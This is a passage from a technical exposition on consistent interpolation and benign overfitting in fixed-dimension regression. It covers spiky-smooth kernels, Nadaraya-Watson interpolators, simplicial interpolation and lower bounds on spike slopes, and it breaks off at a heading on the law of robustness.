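We can estimate that contribution in one dimension. A Laplace spike of height h adds h²γ to the integral of the square. With the bandwidth above, a thousand spikes with heights of about σ therefore add about 0.00006σ² to the excess risk, compared with about 0.67σ² for the straight-line interpolant. The spiky-smooth interpolant thus has almost the same average error as ridge regression, and it is consistent whenever ridge regression is.

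### How large ρ has to be

The theorem requires ρₙ → 0 and nρₙ⁴ → ∞ for the last step. These conditions need careful reading because Haas and colleagues normalize ρ in two different ways. Their setup averages the squared errors over the sample, so the matrix with the ridge is Kₛ + nρI. The proof of the theorem instead uses Kₛ + ρI, which is what the combined kernel produces.

The conditions λₙ → 0 and nλₙ⁴ → ∞ make sense for the ridge λ of the averaged objective, so the multiple in front of the spiky component should be ρ = nλₙ. For example, λₙ = n^(−1/5) satisfies both conditions and gives ρ = n^(4/5), which is about 250 when n = 1,000. So ρ is small compared with n but large compared with 1. A large ρ does not make the spikes tall, since their heights still equal the residuals of ridge regression.

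The factor of n can decide whether the method works. Hou and colleagues apply the conditions literally to a concrete kernel, the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network plus n^(−1/5) times a Laplace kernel of bandwidth n^(−3/d). This corresponds to a ridge of λ = n^(−6/5). The n-th eigenvalue of the tangent kernel is of order n^(−(1 + 1/d)), which is at least as large as the ridge when d ≥ 5. With so small a ridge, the smooth part overfits by a constant fraction, and the inconsistency theorem for ordinary kernel estimators applies to it. The proposed interpolant should therefore be inconsistent for d ≥ 5, although Hou and colleagues state consistency without restricting d. Multiplying the spiky component by n^(4/5) instead would solve the problem. The proof's comparison with ridge regression holds for either choice and is easier with a larger ρ.

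### Interpolation at the optimal rate

Since the spiky-smooth interpolant imitates ridge regression so closely, it can also inherit its speed of convergence. Suppose that f∗ is bounded and has a finite Sobolev norm of order s∗, that the density of the inputs has positive upper and lower bounds, and that the noise satisfies a moment condition that holds for Gaussian noise. Take a smooth component whose function space is a Sobolev space of order s, where s exceeds both s∗ and d/2. With a slightly narrower spike and a suitable ρ, Haas and colleagues show that the excess risk is, with high probability, at most a constant times

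n^(−s∗/(s∗ + d/2)) log² n.

The exponent equals 2s∗/(2s∗ + d), the minimax exponent without an adversary. The proof takes its rate for ridge regression from Fischer and Steinwart's *Sobolev Norm Learning Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithms* (2017), which does not require the target to lie in the kernel's function space. When s∗ > d/2, that paper's lower bounds show that no estimator can improve on this rate by more than a factor of log² n.

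The best ridge is of order n^(−s/(s∗ + d/2)). Hou and colleagues give the same exponent for the optimal ridge when s = s∗. Their objective averages the squared errors instead of summing them, so the multiple of the spiky component has to be n times the ridge. With d = 1, s∗ = 1 and s = 2, the ridge is n^(−4/3) and the multiple is n^(−1/3). If we used n^(−4/3) as the multiple, the error from noise would fall only like n^(−5/12) rather than n^(−2/3). At n = 1,000, ignoring constants, that is 0.056 rather than 0.01.

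Haas and colleagues conclude that, with the right kernel, overfitting is neither intrinsically helpful nor harmful for generalization in this setting. All of the estimator's accuracy comes from its ridge regression component, and the spikes only make it fit the training labels perfectly. The theorem shows that benign overfitting is possible in fixed dimension, but it gives no reason to prefer the interpolator to ridge regression alone.

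### The nugget effect and other relatives

The idea of splitting an interpolant into a simple part that predicts and a spiky part that fits the noise comes from research on high-dimensional regression, where the split arises without special design. Haas and colleagues build the split into the kernel so that it also occurs in low dimension. *Benign Overfitting with Quantum Kernels* (2025) applies the same approach to quantum kernels, which measure the similarity of two inputs by encoding them as quantum states.

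*On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, from about the same time, contains a special case of the construction. Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit take a Laplace kernel on the circle and add a copy that is 50 times narrower. When the target function is the cosine, the interpolant closely resembles ridge regression except near the training points. They prove no theorem about this modified kernel, but their exact error formula for evenly spaced points gives a second explanation of why it helps.

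On a grid of N points, two waves whose frequencies differ by a multiple of N look identical. For each group of indistinguishable frequencies, the error from noise is proportional to

(sum of the squared Fourier coefficients) / (sum of the coefficients)²,

where the coefficients are those of the kernel. If one frequency dominates its group, the ratio is close to 1. If m frequencies have equal coefficients, it is 1/m. A narrow bump adds a long, flat tail to the kernel's Fourier spectrum, so the interpolant fits the noise with many frequencies at once. Their waves add up at the grid points and mostly cancel in between.

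An infinitely narrow bump gives a perfectly flat tail. Beaglehole and co-authors point out that adding a ridge to the kernel matrix amounts to adding such a bump to the kernel. Geostatisticians have long used this limiting case, which they call the nugget effect. Two drill samples taken side by side can differ a lot in gold content because one happens to contain a nugget. Geostatisticians therefore model the covariance between two locations as a smooth function of distance plus a constant τ² that applies only when the locations coincide.

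Kriging, the standard interpolation method in geostatistics, then uses the same matrix as ridge regression, Kₛ + τ²I. It returns the measured value at each sampled location and the ridge regression prediction everywhere else, so the surface jumps at every data point. Haas and colleagues note that this discontinuous kernel also gives a consistent interpolator, provided no single input has positive probability. In this limit consistent interpolation becomes almost trivial, because one can take any consistent estimator and overwrite its values at the n training points.

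The spiky-smooth kernel differs from a nugget in that its positive bandwidth makes the estimator continuous. Haas and colleagues need that continuity to translate the kernel into an activation function for a neural network. The interpretation also differs. A nugget can represent real variation on a very small scale, in which case the measured value is the right prediction at that location. In the regression model used here, the deviation is label noise, so reproducing it at the training point is an error, though one that hardly affects the average.

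### The same function space but different constants

The spiky-smooth kernel's consistency seems to contradict the inconsistency theorems. If both components are Laplace kernels, they have the same Sobolev function space, and Haas and colleagues prove that their sum has that space too. The sum therefore has exactly the same function space as an ordinary Laplace kernel, which is inconsistent.

The two kernels measure those functions differently. Under the combined kernel, the squared norm of f is the smallest value of

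‖f₁‖ₛ² + ‖f₂‖_γ²/ρ

over all ways of writing f as a sum f₁ + f₂, where the subscripts s and γ refer to the norms of the two components. A function can therefore put each of its features where it costs least. Take one dimension, ρ = 1 and γ = 0.001, and consider the single spike exp(−|x|/γ). On the whole line, the squared norm for a Laplace kernel with bandwidth 1 is half the sum of the integrals of f² and f′², which is about 500 for this spike. Under the combined kernel its squared norm is at most 1, because the spike is just the narrow kernel's own bump.

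If two kernels have the same function space, their norms agree only up to constant factors, which exist for any fixed ρ and γ. The constant for the squared norms is at least 500 in this example and at least ρ/(2γ) in general. With ρ fixed and γ chosen according to the consistency theorem, it grows faster than n². No single constant therefore works for the whole sequence of kernels, so the sequence does not satisfy the norm condition of the inconsistency theorem. In the norm of the ordinary Laplace kernel, n spikes of height σ have a squared norm greater than σ²n³, while the minimum-norm interpolant of n random points has a squared norm of order only n² log n.

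Any one kernel in the sequence would still fail if we kept it fixed as the sample grew. If we keep γ at 0.001 and collect more data in one dimension, the gaps between training points eventually become much smaller than the width of the spikes. Neighbouring spikes then overlap, K_γ is no longer close to the identity, and the interpolant goes back to joining the labels by straight lines. Its excess risk returns to (2/3)σ². The spikes therefore have to get narrower as the sample grows. Haas and colleagues know of no rigorous proof that minimum-norm interpolation can be consistent in fixed dimension with one kernel for all n. Non-rigorous calculations by others suggest that a kernel whose i-th eigenvalue decays like 1/i, up to a power of log i, might make this possible.

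The tangent kernels of very wide ReLU networks have the same function space at every depth. Some theorists had concluded from this that depth makes no difference to these networks, but Haas and colleagues consider that too simple because it ignores the constants that relate the norms.

### From kernels to activation functions

The activation function of a very wide neural network helps to determine its tangent kernel. To make such a network interpolate harmlessly, one would have to find an activation function that produces a spiky-smooth kernel. Simon, Anand and DeWeese (2021), in *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed how to go from a kernel to an activation function. Their result concerns inputs on a sphere and kernels that depend only on the cosine c of the angle between two inputs. If such a kernel is valid in every dimension, it has the form

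K(c) = Σ aₖcᵏ, with all aₖ ≥ 0.

The construction uses an activation function φ that is a sum Σ bₖhₖ of Hermite polynomials, where hₖ has degree k and the polynomials are orthogonal under the standard Gaussian distribution. If z₁ and z₂ are standard Gaussian variables with correlation c, the average of hₖ(z₁)hₗ(z₂) is cᵏ when k = l and zero otherwise.

In a randomly initialised network with one hidden layer and no biases, the inputs that a hidden unit receives for two data points are just such a pair of Gaussian variables. The kernel for training only the last layer is the average of φ(z₁)φ(z₂), which equals Σ bₖ²cᵏ. Training the first layer as well adds c times the derivative of this sum with respect to c. The neural tangent kernel is therefore

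Σ (k + 1) bₖ² cᵏ.

To obtain a given kernel, one sets bₖ = ±√(aₖ/(k + 1)). The signs are arbitrary, so many activation functions produce the same kernel.

Haas and colleagues apply this recipe to a narrow Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ). Because the distance is squared here, the width of the spike is about √γ rather than γ. On the unit sphere the kernel equals exp(2(c − 1)/γ), and its coefficients are

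aₖ = e^(−2/γ) (2/γ)ᵏ / k!,

the probabilities of a Poisson distribution with mean 2/γ. For γ = 1/5000, nearly all the weight lies on polynomials of degree close to 10,000. (In their own experiments, Simon and colleagues used polynomials only up to degree 5, which is far too low for such a spike.)

The choice of signs now matters a great deal in practice. If all signs are positive, the activation function explodes for large inputs, and with random signs it both oscillates and explodes. If the signs follow the pattern plus, plus, minus, minus, the result is very close to a rapid sine wave:

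ω(x) = √γ sin(√(2/γ) x + π/4).

We can check this approximation with the formulas that Simon and colleagues give for the tangent kernels of sines and cosines. Combining them shows that the tangent kernel of ω is exactly

(c + γ/2) exp(2(c − 1)/γ).

When c is close to 1, the first factor is close to 1, which leaves the Gaussian kernel. When c is not close to 1, the exponential is so small that the first factor makes no difference.

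At γ = 1/5000 the added term is 0.014 sin(100x + π/4), a ripple barely visible next to the ReLU function. It can still produce a kernel of height 1 because its slope reaches √2 for every γ, so small changes in the first-layer weights noticeably affect the output. Training only the last layer makes no use of this slope, so the ripple then needs an amplitude of √2 instead of √γ.

Adding two activation functions adds their kernels only if the functions use different Hermite polynomials, because the coefficients enter as squares. For a narrow spike this nearly holds, since the smooth part mostly uses low degrees and the ripple very high ones. Haas and colleagues prove a bound on the discrepancy when both components are Gaussian kernels. For tangent kernels, the bound is too loose to be useful. If the smooth component has bandwidth 1, the bound allows a mean squared discrepancy of about 25γ, while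 the ripple itself has a mean square of only ργ/2. Their numerical checks are more reassuring, with errors between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹⁵ that shrink as the spikes get narrower. They don't prove a corresponding bound for the sum of ReLU and the sine wave, which they use in their experiment.

### Fifteen points on a circle

For that experiment, Haas and colleagues drew 15 points uniformly from the unit circle. The true function was the first coordinate, x₁, and the labels had Gaussian noise with variance 0.25. They trained two networks with one hidden layer of 20,000 units, one with the ReLU activation and one with ReLU plus the ripple at γ = 1/5000. At this width, the networks behave much like their tangent kernels. An antisymmetric initialisation made both networks start from the zero function. They trained both networks for 2,500 passes over the data and measured the test error on 10,000 fresh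 points.

Both networks fitted the noisy labels. The ReLU network's test error rose as it did so, whereas the network with the ripple quickly reached zero training error and had a nearly optimal test error. Haas and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with new data and initial weights. The ReLU networks' predictions were right on average but varied widely from run to run. Those of the networks with the ripple were slightly biased towards zero and varied much less, as one would expect from a method that imitates ridge regression. A ReLU network stopped at exactly the right moment would have predicted about as well as a network with the ripple.

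Kernel regression on the same kind of data gave similar results. A spiky-smooth kernel with ρ = 1 and a spike bandwidth of 0.01 had slightly more bias than an ordinary Laplace kernel but less variance.

Because the activation function is the sum of a ReLU and a ripple, the trained network splits into two parts whose outputs add up to the full network's output. Both parts keep all the trained weights, but one uses only the ReLU and the other only the ripple. The ReLU part was close to the true function. The ripple part matched the label noise at the training points and stayed near zero between them, though less reliably than the spiky part of the kernel interpolant.

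The hidden units produce spikes only in combination. Each unit contributes a wave over the circle, with its own frequency and phase, and training adjusts the weights so that the waves reinforce each other at the training points and mostly cancel elsewhere. Splitting the network's function into a smooth part and a ripple part shows that it fits the data in the same two-part way as the kernel, and suggests that the ripple part could be discarded after training.

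An experiment with fifteen points can show that such a network is trainable and that its spikes appear where the theory predicts, but not that the excess risk tends to zero as the sample grows. The conditions were also favourable, because the target is linear in the input, which is very easy for a ReLU network, and the spikes were usually far apart. The average gap between neighbours on the circle was 0.42, about 30 times the width of a spike. Haas and colleagues report that other amplitudes and frequencies of the ripple performed worse, so the result depends on a good choice of both.

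Larger samples would need much narrower spikes. Among 1,000 random points on the circle, the closest two are typically about 0.000006 apart. Spikes narrow enough to separate them would need a ripple with a frequency above 200,000, compared with 100 in the experiment. These results don't show whether gradient descent can train a network with such an activation function, or how wide the network would have to be. Haas and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and leave open how to design suitable activation functions for more complex architectures and data sets.

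## Other consistent interpolators and what they share

Methods for consistent interpolation in fixed dimension existed before the spiky-smooth kernel. Most of them average nearby labels, and none minimises a norm, but they produce the same kind of curve.

### Weights that become infinite at a training point

The Nadaraya-Watson estimator predicts a weighted average of the training labels,

f̂(x) = Σ wᵢ(x)Yᵢ / Σ wᵢ(x),

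where the weight wᵢ(x) decreases with the distance from x to Xᵢ. With bounded weights this is an ordinary smoothing method. Now let the weight be ‖x − Xᵢ‖^(−a) for some a > 0. As x approaches Xᵢ, the weight of Yᵢ grows without limit while all the other weights stay bounded, so the average tends to Yᵢ. Away from the training points many labels can contribute, which gives their noise a chance to average out.

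Donald Shepard proposed this in 1968 for two-dimensional data, with a = 2, and the method became popular in image processing. Devroye, Györfi and Krzyżak independently proposed it in 1998. They set a = d, called the result the Hilbert kernel estimate and proved that it is consistent, as Chhor, Sigalla and Tsybakov (2022) recount in *Benign overfitting and adaptive nonparametric regression*.

A rough calculation shows why a = d works. If the inputs are spread evenly, the distance to the i-th nearest training point grows like i^(1/d), so its weight falls like i^(−a/d). At a = d the weights are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows like log n. The nearest label's share of the total weight therefore shrinks as n grows, but very slowly. A single label outweighs all the others combined only in a ball around its training point that takes up about 1/(n log n) of the volume. The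 n balls together take up about 1/log n, and the noise adds about σ²/log n to the excess risk, or roughly 0.14σ² for a thousand points and 0.07σ² for a million.

However, Devroye and his co-authors proved that the prediction at any fixed input almost surely fails to converge as the sample grows, even when the true function is constant. The n-th training point has a chance of about 1/(n log n) of landing close enough to dominate the prediction there, and these chances add up to infinity, so it keeps happening. The estimate is still consistent because only a small share of inputs is affected at any given sample size.

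In *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025) study other exponents in classification with labels +1 and −1. Each training label is flipped with probability p, and the prediction is the sign of the weighted average. If a > d, the sum of the weights converges, so a fixed number of neighbours decides the prediction however large the sample is. In this case, which they call tempered, the limiting error is at most of order p, up to a power of log(1/p), and at least a constant times some power of p.

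If the exponent a is smaller than the dimension d, distant points keep a constant share of the total weight, and for some true functions the error stays above a positive constant even as the noise level p tends to zero. In their example, a small ball with true label −1 lies inside a much more heavily populated ring with true label +1, and the ring's points outweigh the ball's everywhere inside the ball. They simulated a one-dimensional version with 2,000 points, about 10% of them in the −1 region. As the exponent fell below 1, the error quickly reached 0.1 at every noise level. As the exponent rose above 1, the error increased gradually and depended on the noise. For data on the surface of a sphere in three-dimensional space, the best exponent was 2, the dimension of the surface. If the dimension of the data is uncertain, an exponent that is too large is therefore safer than one that is too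 small.

### Optimal rates from a cut-off

The Hilbert kernel estimate has no bandwidth to tune, because rescaling all distances multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) adds a tuning parameter, k, by averaging only the k nearest labels. Each is weighted by t^(−a), where t is its point's distance from x divided by the distance to the (k+1)-th neighbour. *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?* (Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov, 2018) applies the same weight formula to all points within a bandwidth h. Both papers require a < d/2. This does not contradict the result that overfitting is catastrophic for a < d, because the cut-off removes the distant points that cause it.

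The condition a < d/2 keeps the variance of the weights finite. For a uniformly random point in a ball, the mean of t^(−a) is d/(d − a) and the mean of t^(−2a) is d/(d − 2a), which is infinite once a reaches d/2. For large k, the error from noise is therefore about

(σ²/k) · (d − a)² / (d(d − 2a)).

A plain average of k labels has an error of σ²/k, so the remaining factor is how much interpolation multiplies that error. With d = 1, the factor is 1.125 at a = 0.25 but rises to 13 at a = 0.49. With d = 10 and a = 1, it is 1.01. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra point out that the condition becomes easier to satisfy in higher dimensions, where the region close to the singularity has less volume. By the same kind of estimate, exponents between d/2 and d still average out the noise, but more slowly than 1/k, so the condition is needed for the 1/k rate but not for consistency.

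With d = 1, a = 0.25 and k = 100, the hundred weights add up to about 133. A label at one thousandth of the neighbourhood's radius has a weight of 5.6, so it determines only about 4% of the prediction. The label would outweigh the others combined only if its point lay within about three billionths of the radius.

Once the noise is controlled, the usual trade-off applies. A larger neighbourhood averages more labels but includes points where the true function differs more. For a target of Hölder smoothness β, k of order n^(2β/(2β + d)) balances these effects best and gives the minimax rate. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra prove this for uniform inputs and β up to 1. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov extend it to β up to 2 and non-uniform densities, although for β > 1 the density must also be smooth.

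A weighted average can't exploit smoothness beyond that, so Chhor and colleagues fit a polynomial around each x by weighted least squares and use its value at x as the prediction. When x is close to a training point, that point's weight is so large that it forces the polynomial through the point's label. With a suitable degree, the estimator interpolates with high probability and attains the minimax rate for any β.

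They also remove the need to know β, as long as it doesn't exceed a chosen maximum. They split the sample in half, compute interpolators of one half for a grid of smoothness values, and keep the one with the smallest squared error on the other half. They then repeat this with the halves swapped. Finally, they blend the two selected interpolators so that, close to any data point, the one that fits that point gets all the weight. The result fits both halves and still converges at the optimal rate.

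Interpolation worsens the constant factor in the error, which the convergence rate doesn't show. Chhor and colleagues simulated 80 points on the interval from −2 to 2, with noise variance 0.5 and the true function x³ − x. The mean squared error was 0.037 with singular weights and 0.013 with ordinary bounded weights. Running a short median filter over the interpolating curve removed the small spikes and reduced the error to 0.013.

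They don't find the optimal rate surprising, since one can always add thin spikes to an accurate estimator by hand. But they are impressed that singular weights produce the spikes automatically.

### Histograms with corrected data points

Mücke and Steinwart (2019), in *Global Minima of DNNs*, add the spikes by hand to show how little one can infer from a perfect fit. They divide the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ into cells of equal width and predict the average label in each cell. They then place a tiny box of half-width at most 2^(−n) around every training point and predict that point's label inside it. They shift the grid so that no box crosses a cell boundary and make the boxes small enough not to overlap.

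If the cells shrink at a suitable rate, this inflated histogram is consistent, and for targets of smoothness up to 1 it attains the minimax rate up to a logarithmic factor. Reversing the sign of every cell average and correcting the boxes again gives another function in the same class that fits the training data just as well. This function converges to −f∗, so its excess risk tends to four times that of always predicting zero. Other choices of cell width give interpolators that converge to f∗ arbitrarily slowly.

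Mücke and Steinwart reproduce both versions with ReLU networks that have two hidden layers, of at least 4dn and 2n units. These architectures therefore contain both excellent and terrible networks with zero training error, and telling them apart requires held-out data. They describe their training algorithm as useless in practice, so the result shows that these networks exist but not which ones gradient descent finds.

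### Random forests and AdaBoost

An early form of the idea came from research on classifiers used in practice. A random forest takes a majority vote among many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the data until it fits that resample exactly. AdaBoost also combines trees by voting, but each round gives more weight to the points the latest tree got wrong. Both can fit noisy training labels perfectly and still predict well. Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, attribute this to a "spiked-smooth" decision surface, in which averaging many interpolating trees confines the effect of each noisy label to a very small region.

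Their simplest example has no signal. Each point has the label +1 with probability p > 1/2, so the best rule always predicts +1. They space n training points so that no two share a coordinate value, and the trees may split only halfway between neighbouring values. This divides the cube into nᵈ cells. The best interpolator predicts −1 only in the cells that contain a −1 label, which make up a share

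(1 − p)n / nᵈ

of the cube. With n = 20, d = 2 and p = 0.75, it is wrong in 5 of 400 cells. An interpolator that splits on only one coordinate is wrong in 5 of 20 strips, or a quarter of the square.

Wyner and colleagues then trained real classifiers on 400 such points in the square, 80 of them labelled −1. The nearest-neighbour rule correctly predicted +1 on 79% of the square, AdaBoost on 87% and a random forest on 94%. In 20 dimensions, with a fifth of 5,000 training points labelled −1, AdaBoost's error on fresh inputs peaked at 14.3% after nine rounds. By 1,000 rounds the error had fallen to 0.08%, although the classifier still fitted every training label.

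These results support the explanation, but Wyner and colleagues present it as a conjecture. They give no technical definition of "spiked-smooth" and don't prove that either algorithm is consistent. Averaging interpolators isn't enough on its own to guarantee consistency. In one dimension their formula gives 1 − p for every n, no better than the nearest-neighbour rule. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra describe a random forest that places each split uniformly at random between neighbouring points. In one dimension, as the number of trees grows, its average prediction converges to linear interpolation of the labels, which is inconsistent.

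### Simplicial interpolation

Simplicial interpolation extends those straight lines to higher dimensions. It divides the region between the training points into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) with training points as corners and interpolates linearly within each one. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra show that, for uniform inputs on a polytope and a standard triangulation, the limiting excess risk is at most 2/(d + 2) times the noise variance.

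The bound comes from the weights used inside each simplex, where the prediction is a weighted average of the d + 1 corner labels. At a uniformly random point, the expected square of each weight is 2/((d + 1)(d + 2)), so the d + 1 expected squares add up to 2/(d + 2). For d = 1 this is the two thirds found earlier for straight lines. It falls to 0.17 for d = 10 and 0.02 for d = 100.

Simplicial interpolation is therefore nearly consistent in high dimension. Its error from noise equals that of a plain average of (d + 2)/2 labels, so it shrinks as the dimension d grows but not as more data is added. Like the hats in one dimension, the peaks around noisy labels narrow only as fast as the gaps between data points. The review *Fit without fear* (2021) likewise notes that the method improves on the nearest-neighbour rule without being consistent.

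### Vanishing volume

We can compare all these methods by the size of their spikes. Let the spike at a training point be the region where the prediction lies at least halfway from what the other labels suggest to the point's own label. For evenly spread inputs, the spikes together take up roughly the following shares of the volume:

| Interpolator | Labels behind a typical prediction | Share of the volume in spikes |
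|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 |
| Simplicial interpolation | d + 1 | (d + 1)/2ᵈ |
| Hilbert kernel estimate | n | 1/log n |
| Singular weights with a cut-off, a < d/2 | k, growing with n | below 1/k |
| Inflated histogram | all labels in the cell | at most n · 2^(−nd) |
| Spiky-smooth kernel | n, through ridge regression | below 1/n |

As n grows, the share stays the same for the inconsistent methods in the first two rows and tends to zero for the others.

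Every consistent interpolator must have this property. If the density of the inputs is at least μ, the region where the estimator differs from f∗ by more than ε has volume at most the excess risk divided by με². Consistency means that the excess risk tends to zero, so this volume does too. Since there are n training points, the volume of the region around a typical noisy label where the error exceeds ε must shrink faster than 1/n.

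The estimator must also be accurate between the spikes, because vanishing spike volume is not sufficient for consistency. The histogram with reversed signs has equally small boxes but converges to the wrong function. The estimators in the examples above become accurate between the spikes by combining more and more labels as the sample grows.

In high-dimensional linear regression, the interpolant can't fit noise with narrow spikes, because a linear function has the same slope everywhere. According to Chhor and colleagues, the main conclusion of the literature on this setting is that benign overfitting requires more coefficients than data points, and inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others.

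Suppose each input has a few important coordinates and m further coordinates that are independent with variance ρ/m. If m is much larger than n, the further coordinates give each training input an inner product of about ρ with itself and almost zero with the others. They therefore add roughly ρI to the matrix of inner products, as the narrow kernel does in the spiky-smooth construction. Fitting noise with these coordinates adds about nσ²/m to the excess risk, or 0.001σ² for a thousand points and a million coordinates. Each noisy label causes a tiny error at almost every input, rather than a large error in a tiny region. In fixed dimension there are too few directions to spread the noise over, so a consistent interpolator has to confine it to a small volume.

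## How narrow and how steep the spikes must be

A spike that reaches a noisy label inside a very small region must be steep. A smaller excess risk requires narrower spikes, so an upper limit on the excess risk implies a lower limit on the slope. The bound below comes from an elementary derivation, not a published theorem, though one published result is close to it.

### A lower bound on the slope

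Let g = f̂ − f∗ be the error function, and suppose its slope is at most L, meaning |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs. Suppose also that |g| is at least σ/2 at a fraction c of the training points. For an exact interpolator, g(Xᵢ) is the label noise ξᵢ, so c is about 0.62 if the noise is Gaussian. The lemma of Haas and colleagues on errors at training points implies that estimators that overfit by only a constant fraction meet a similar condition, with a smaller constant in place of 1/2.

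Within a distance of σ/(4L) from such a point, g changes by at most σ/4, so |g| stays above σ/4 throughout a ball. Write v for the volume of the unit ball and μ for the lower bound on the density of the inputs. If the balls do not overlap, the excess risk ε satisfies

ε ≥ μ · (σ²/16) · c n v (σ/(4L))ᵈ.

Solving for L gives

L ≥ C σ (nσ²/ε)^(1/d),

where C depends on c, d and μ but not on n. (A small ball that sticks out of the cube keeps at least a share 2^(−d) of its volume, which only changes C.)

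Balls around random training points can overlap, in which case the sum counts some regions more than once. To avoid this, we fix a small constant κ and discard every point that has another training point within 2κn^(−1/d). The expected number of neighbours this close to a given point is proportional to κᵈ, so for a suitable κ, at least half of the noisy points remain with high probability. If σ/(4L) is at most κn^(−1/d), the remaining balls are disjoint and the bound holds with c/2 in place of c. If σ/(4L) is larger, we can shrink the balls to radius κn^(−1/d), which makes them disjoint with a constant total volume. The excess risk is then at least a constant times σ², so this case is impossible once ε is small enough compared with σ².

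The same count shows that the estimator is steep near at least half of the remaining noisy points. Around each of these points, we take the largest ball in which |g| stays above σ/4, up to radius κn^(−1/d). These balls are disjoint and their total volume is at most 16ε/(μσ²), so at least half of them have a radius of order (ε/(nσ²))^(1/d) or less. The error at the centers of these small balls drops by at least σ/4 over that distance. A continuous target hardly changes over so short a distance, so the estimator must be steep there.

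In one dimension we can work out the constant. A spike of height h whose sides have slope at most L adds at least 2h³/(3L) to the integral of the square. Averaged over Gaussian labels, this gives

ε ≥ 1.06 nσ³/L,

apart from a few overlaps. For the thousand points of pure noise with σ = 1, triangular spikes of half-width 0.000001 have an excess risk of about 0.0007. According to the bound, any interpolator with that risk has a slope of at least 1.6 million somewhere. The actual slopes are about one million at a label one standard deviation from the truth and more than three million at the tallest spike.

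### Spike widths at the optimal rate

For a target of smoothness β, the best possible excess risk is of order n^(−2β/(2β + d)). Inserting this into the bound gives a slope of at least order

n^((4β + d)/(d(2β + d))).

The exponent lies between 1/d for very rough targets and 2/d for very smooth ones. Smoother targets allow a lower excess risk, so the spikes must be narrower. With d = 1 and β = 1, the slope grows like n^(5/3), which is about 100,000 for a thousand points. With d = 10 and β = 1, it grows only like n^0.12.

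Peng and Yang give a matching construction. Their interpolator equals a rate-optimal estimator except within a radius τ of each training point. Inside that radius it may follow any curve that stays as close to the optimal estimator as the largest nearby residual allows. They show that the interpolator keeps the optimal rate if τ is at most of order

n^(−(4β + d)/(d(2β + d))),

provided that d ≤ 4 or β < d/(d − 4). This radius is the inverse of the slope bound, so typical spikes need not be steeper than the bound requires. For smoother targets in five or more dimensions, their condition is stricter, because their general upper bound also includes the target's variation across a distance τ. Without an adversary, the volume of the spikes alone would allow the larger radius.

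The consistency theorem of Haas and colleagues uses a narrower bandwidth, of order n^(−2/d) divided by log n and an arbitrarily small power of n. Leaving those two factors aside, it is narrower than the radius above by a factor of n^(1/(2β + d)). For n = 1,000 and β = 1, and with the constants in the first two columns of lengths ignored, the values are:

| Dimension | Typical spacing | Radius sufficient for the optimal rate | Bandwidth in the kernel theorem |
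|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00000006 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.00006 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.016 |

The difference arises because the kernel proof keeps the spikes separate even at the closest pair of training points, which are typically about n^(−2/d) apart. Peng and Yang build their spikes by hand and can let a few overlap. In both constructions, the required width shrinks more slowly with n when d is larger, and Haas and colleagues point out that the spikes' derivatives can then grow more slowly too.

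The labels of the closest pair of inputs usually differ by about σ, so every exact interpolator of random inputs has a slope of order σn^(2/d) somewhere, whatever its excess risk. Under the kernel theorem, all the spikes are about that steep, up to the same small factors.

As a result, we cannot distinguish a good interpolator from a bad one by its maximum slope. For a thousand random points on the unit interval, the smallest possible maximum slope is the largest value of |Yᵢ − Yⱼ|/|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|, typically about 1.6 million in the pure-noise example. Joining the labels with straight lines achieves this minimum and has an excess risk of 0.67. So does a function that is zero except for spikes with sides of exactly that slope, but its excess risk is about 0.0007. The two differ in their steepness at a typical training point, which is what the derivation above restricts.

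### Maximum, average and pointwise gradients

The average squared gradient behaves quite differently from the maximum. A conical spike of height σ and radius w has a squared slope of σ²/w² on a volume proportional to wᵈ. For n spikes, the average squared gradient is therefore of order

nσ² w^(d − 2).

In one dimension the average squared gradient grows as the spikes narrow, and for the thousand spikes of half-width 0.000001 it is about two billion. In two dimensions it doesn't depend on the width if the spikes are cones. Spikes with a logarithmic profile can lower it, but only by a factor of log(1/w). In three or more dimensions it tends to zero if the spikes narrow fast enough. With d = 10, a thousand cones of height 1 and radius 0.016 have slopes of about 60, but their average squared gradient is only about 10⁻¹¹.

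In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) make the same point for high-dimensional data, which can be interpolated with an exponentially small average squared gradient. With the Sobolev norms of kernel methods, however, narrower spikes always have a larger norm, because the order of these norms exceeds d/2.

The gradient at a single point can be even less informative. Consider the singular weights t^(−a) from the previous section. Near a training point, let W be the total weight of the other labels and m their weighted average, both of which vary slowly. The prediction at distance t is then

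m + (Yᵢ − m)/(1 + W tᵃ).

For a < 1 the curve has an infinitely steep tip at the training point, and for a = 1 it has an ordinary corner. For a > 1 the gradient at the training point is zero, because near that point the prediction differs from the label by an amount that scales as tᵃ. The condition a < d/2 for the optimal rate allows a > 1 in three or more dimensions.

For instance, with d = 10, a = 2 and 100 neighbours, W is about 125. The prediction is flat at the training point but has moved halfway to m at a distance of 9% of the neighbourhood's radius. A robustness check that computes gradients only at training inputs would miss this spike. A check at random test inputs would usually miss it too, since almost all of those inputs lie outside the spikes.

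Robustness to an adversary with radius r depends on the largest change in the prediction within r of the input. If the maximum slope is L, this change is at most Lr, so a small maximum slope guarantees robustness, but a large one does not imply vulnerability. For example, adding 10⁻⁶ sin(10¹²x) to an estimator creates slopes of up to a million but changes no prediction by more than a millionth. The steep regions may also be more than r away from most inputs.

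Once r is larger than the width of the spikes, narrowing them further increases the slope but does not help the adversary. The damage then depends on how many spikes are within distance r of the input and how tall they are. Adversarial risk accounts for both, but a small average squared gradient or a zero gradient at one point does not guarantee robustness.

### The law of robustness

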